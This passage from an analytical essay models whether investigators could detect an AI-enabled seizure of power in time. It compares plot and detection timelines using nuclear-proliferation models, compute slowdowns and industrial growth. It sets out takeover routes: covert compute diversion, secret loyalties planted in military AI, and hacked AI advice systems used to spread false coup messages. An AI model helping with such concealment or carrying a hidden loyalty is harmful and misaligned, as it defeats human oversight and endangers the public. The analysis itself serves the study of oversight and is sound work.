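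The moonshot postpones that date by almost three years in the Disruptive AI scenario, but by only four months in the Transformative AI scenario. Allison and Herzog found that when concealment improves quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. Upgrading investigators' tools earlier would likewise help more than making the upgrades larger if AI shortened conversion from years to months. A plot that took seven months could begin and end between two upgrades.

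The model can't predict how likely a secret program is, and Allison and Herzog say they built it to structure the analysis, not to forecast. They chose several parameters because the values seemed plausible, and left out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics. Some of the model's pessimism comes directly from its assumptions. P can approach 120, but even the moonshot raises D only to 82, so detection can never regain the lead once concealment has matured.

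One of their sensitivity results doesn't fit the formula. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected programs in the fast scenarios. But that change lowers the chance of escaping detection from 90% to 85%, so the number should fall by only about 6%.

When applied to an AI power grab, the model's main omission is whether detection comes early enough to stop the attempt. It only distinguishes detected programs from undetected ones. The model also concerns states that need uranium or plutonium, whose production leaves physical traces. Inspectors concentrate on that production because final assembly of a nuclear weapon can take place in a small laboratory. A power grab that uses only software may have no equivalent bottleneck for outsiders to watch.

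### Hidden computing is slower computing

Limited computing capacity may slow plotters while they are still trying to gain a capability lead. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions that followed its *AI 2040* scenario, gives a best guess that such an explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing capacity, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

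This creates a conflict between hiding a project and finishing it quickly. The estimate covers only a tenfold reduction, but it can be extended to other amounts if every further tenfold reduction has the same effect:

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀(full computing ÷ available computing))

The last column applies this to an invented acceleration that would take four months with all of a company's computing.

| Share of the company's computing | Slowdown | Range | Time needed |
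|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | | 4 months |
| A fifth | 3.5 times | 2.4 to 4.3 times | 14 months |
| A tenth | 6 times | 3.5 to 8 times | 2 years |
| A hundredth | 36 times | 12 to 64 times | 12 years |

Outsiders drawing up a compute balance would usually miss the diversion of a fifth of a company's compute, but a diversion that size would give them ten more months to notice other signs. They would almost certainly miss a diversion of one percent, but over the 12 years the secret project would then take, the company's rivals and its own official research would probably overtake it.

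Astral Codex Ten reports a similar result for the *AI 2040* treaty. An uncontrolled intelligence explosion might take a year or two, but a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors couldn't trace would need more than a decade. By the formula above, having only that share of computing power would slow the project by a factor of 10 to 44, so an explosion that would otherwise take one year would take at least ten. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

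The trade-off is a good reason for optimism about secret projects that work alone, but company insiders don't have to work alone. They can start with the company's best model and copy every improvement its other researchers make, so their secret project only has to add whatever else the plotters need. A commenter below the post makes a similar distinction for the treaty, saying that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power doesn't.

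A chief executive could also speed up research openly, using all the company's computing, and keep only the purpose secret. This would remove the delay from limited computing. The slowdown estimate is almost no help in predicting how long it would take to plant a secret loyalty in a model by fine-tuning, because that requires very little computing.

The AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. It is also unsure how much software progress would slow if researchers couldn't run very large experiments. If they could learn nearly as much from small ones, hidden projects would be faster than the table shows.

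### How long would factories and robots take?

Davidson and colleagues expect that AI from one project could contribute more thinking to military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. But a group that wants its own armed force also needs someone to produce motors, batteries and explosives, assemble the weapons and test them.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that if AI and robots did all the work, physical output would double about once a year, instead of once every few decades as it does now. The estimate is based on input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the researcher Damon Binder gives the same figure even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and argues that scarce raw materials would not be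 a hard barrier. Both sources use the same method, so the second does little to confirm the first.

Annual doubling would transform an economy, but it might still be slow for a plotter who starts with little:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(capacity needed ÷ capacity at the start)

| Capacity at the start, as a share of what the plot needs | Time with annual doubling |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 years |
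| 10% | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 71% | 6 months |
| 100% | None |

A group with only 1% of the necessary factories would have to expand for years. Outsiders could photograph the new buildings and look for unusual purchases. At 3% annual growth, which the AI Futures Project describes as economists' mainstream expectation, each doubling would take about 23 years.

The formula applies to an economy that has to make its own machines. A single company can grow much faster by buying machines and parts from others, so the table probably overstates the delay for a small force. But the purchases would create records, and suppliers might notice that a software company was ordering explosives.

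Researchers also still disagree about how fast an automated economy could grow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concluded that most were unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth seemed plausible. But it considered high confidence unjustified, partly because nobody knew how severe physical bottlenecks would be or how strongly regulators would react.

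A plot might not need much industrial growth. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred to a thousand soldiers. If a few thousand armed drones could do the same job, one ordinary factory might be enough, and it would be hard to distinguish in satellite images from a factory making drones for farms.

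A plotter could also wait until the factories exist. If a company builds a large civilian robot industry and then switches to making military drones, most of the physical work happens openly before the switch begins. The remaining delay is the time needed to convert the factories.

The AI Futures Project recounts a related criticism of *AI 2040* by Tom Davidson. Under the treaty in *AI 2040*, countries would keep building data centers, but rules would stop them from using much of the computing power to accelerate AI research. If the rules broke down, that computing power could quickly become available for the prohibited research. Davidson compares this stock of computing power to dry tinder. Robots and automated factories could accumulate in the same way.

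Physical delays are a stronger reason for optimism now than they would be in a highly automated economy. A company that wanted a private robot army today would first have to build an industry that barely exists. In a country that already had millions of general-purpose robots, a plotter might only need to gain control of them.

### When the takeover needs only software

A group that hacks the armed forces' AI systems, or has planted a secret loyalty in them, doesn't need factories of its own.

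If all 18 months of conversion in the invented example were software work that AI could do ten times faster, the plotters would finish in 1.8 months. Outsiders would need seven months even with instant analysis. Even if a trace appeared on the first day, verification and response would take three months, so outsiders could win only if they both noticed a trace much earlier and acted on it much faster.

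But Davidson and colleagues point out that hacking, a secret loyalty or a flawed chain of command can produce a military coup only after the armed forces have widely deployed autonomous systems. That may take years, and the purchases usually appear in budgets and contracts. Outsiders could therefore see the opportunity growing, although they couldn't tell whether anyone intended to use it.

A secret loyalty could therefore exist for years before the plotters use it, so speed matters less than the chance of finding it at all. If tests had a 5% chance of finding it each year, the chance over five years would be 23%. An annual chance of 20% would raise the five-year chance to 67%. Faster analysis of satellite images would not help, because the images don't show the loyalty.

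A head of state who takes over by legal means faces different delays. Elections usually have fixed dates, courts take time to decide cases, and a legislature may have to confirm appointments. AI could prepare the arguments in minutes, but it couldn't bring forward an election the constitution schedules for next year. Because most of these steps are public, outsiders would be delayed mainly by having to agree on what the steps mean.

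A crisis can remove some of these delays. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a head of state uses AI to attack the country's critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. The government would already be using those powers while investigators were still trying to establish who carried out the attack.

Plotters could also prevent a response without hiding the plot. Coups often succeed because people believe resistance is hopeless. Davidson and colleagues imagine officers who hack an AI advice system that most of the armed forces use, then have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Outsiders might have proof of the plot within hours, but commanders who trusted the false advice might still do nothing.

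To keep power, however, the new rulers would need people to run power stations, repair equipment and collect taxes, unless machines could do that work. If the seizure were exposed soon afterwards, strikes and refusals to obey might still defeat it, because replacing the strikers with AI would require far more automation than the software takeover itself.

The optimistic and pessimistic cases therefore depend on different assumptions about the plot:

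| Kind of plot | Main delay for the plotters | Main delay for outsiders | Value of faster analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons factories | Construction and production | Interpreting the buildings and proving their purpose | Potentially decisive |
| Existing civilian factories | Changing what they produce | Noticing the change | Useful if deliveries or products are visible |
| Hacking military systems | Waiting for deployment; finding vulnerabilities | There may be no trace until the attack | Small |
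| Secret loyalty | Waiting for deployment | Finding the hidden behavior | Small, unless AI also improves the tests |
| Takeover through laws and offices | Elections, courts and appointments | Agreeing on what public actions mean | Moderate |

### How the two sides affect each other

Investigators' efforts to expose a seizure of power can change how long it takes. Drawing on work by the political scientist Vipin Narang, Allison and Herzog describe three strategies that states have used to pursue nuclear weapons. A state can hedge by building legal capacity that it could later turn into weapons, hide a weapons program, or sprint openly toward a bomb. If detection suddenly improves, a state with a hidden program might pause it, abandon it or start sprinting.

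Plotters with an AI project might respond similarly. In the near tie, investigators finish analyzing the trace after 4.5 months, when the plotters have 2.7 months of work left. Suppose a journalist then asks the company for comment, and the plotters halve their remaining time by accepting more risk. They finish after about 5.9 months instead of 7.2, while the outsiders still need 7.5. The journalist may need to ask in order to verify the story, but asking would leave outsiders less time to expose the plot.

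Plotters might also give up when they learn that someone is watching. Davidson and colleagues think many people would try to seize power only if they happened to have an easy opportunity. Detection could deter such people even if it were too slow to stop a determined group.

In the Transformative AI scenario of the nuclear simulations, the moonshot hardly changes the risk if states always make the same number of attempts. If states respond to their chances of success, it lowers the probability of an undetected program from 76% to 59%, because better detection cuts concealment's final lead from about 61 points to 38 and fewer states try. This result depends on an assumed relationship between opportunity and attempts, but it shows a benefit of detection that comparing times alone leaves out.

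AI could also slow investigators down by producing the disinformation and noise that Mulligan expects. In the invented example, tenfold faster analysis saves 4.5 months. If false leads lengthened verification and response from three months to 7.5, outsiders would again need 12 months, as they did without AI. Even a one-month delay would be more than twice as long as the extra time saved by making analysis a hundred times faster instead of ten.

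### Slowing the software work

Outsiders may not need to detect a power grab faster if governments can slow the plotters down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the slowdown proposed in *AI 2040* would spread AI development over about a decade instead of a single year. Astral Codex Ten argues that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding to an intelligence explosion that took only a year or two.

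In the example, limiting AI to doubling the speed of the plotters' software work would stretch that work to six months. With another six months of physical work, conversion would take 12 months. Outsiders with tenfold faster analysis would still need 7.5 months, leaving them 4.5 months to spare. The same limit would help much less against a plot with no physical work. Its 18 months of software work would take nine months, leaving outsiders just 1.5 months to spare, and only if a trace still appeared after four months.

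Such a limit would also have to apply to the plotters. The summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* concludes that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with declared projects. But company insiders could work inside a declared data center.

The slowdown may never happen. According to the same summary, the people who proposed the plan give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance.
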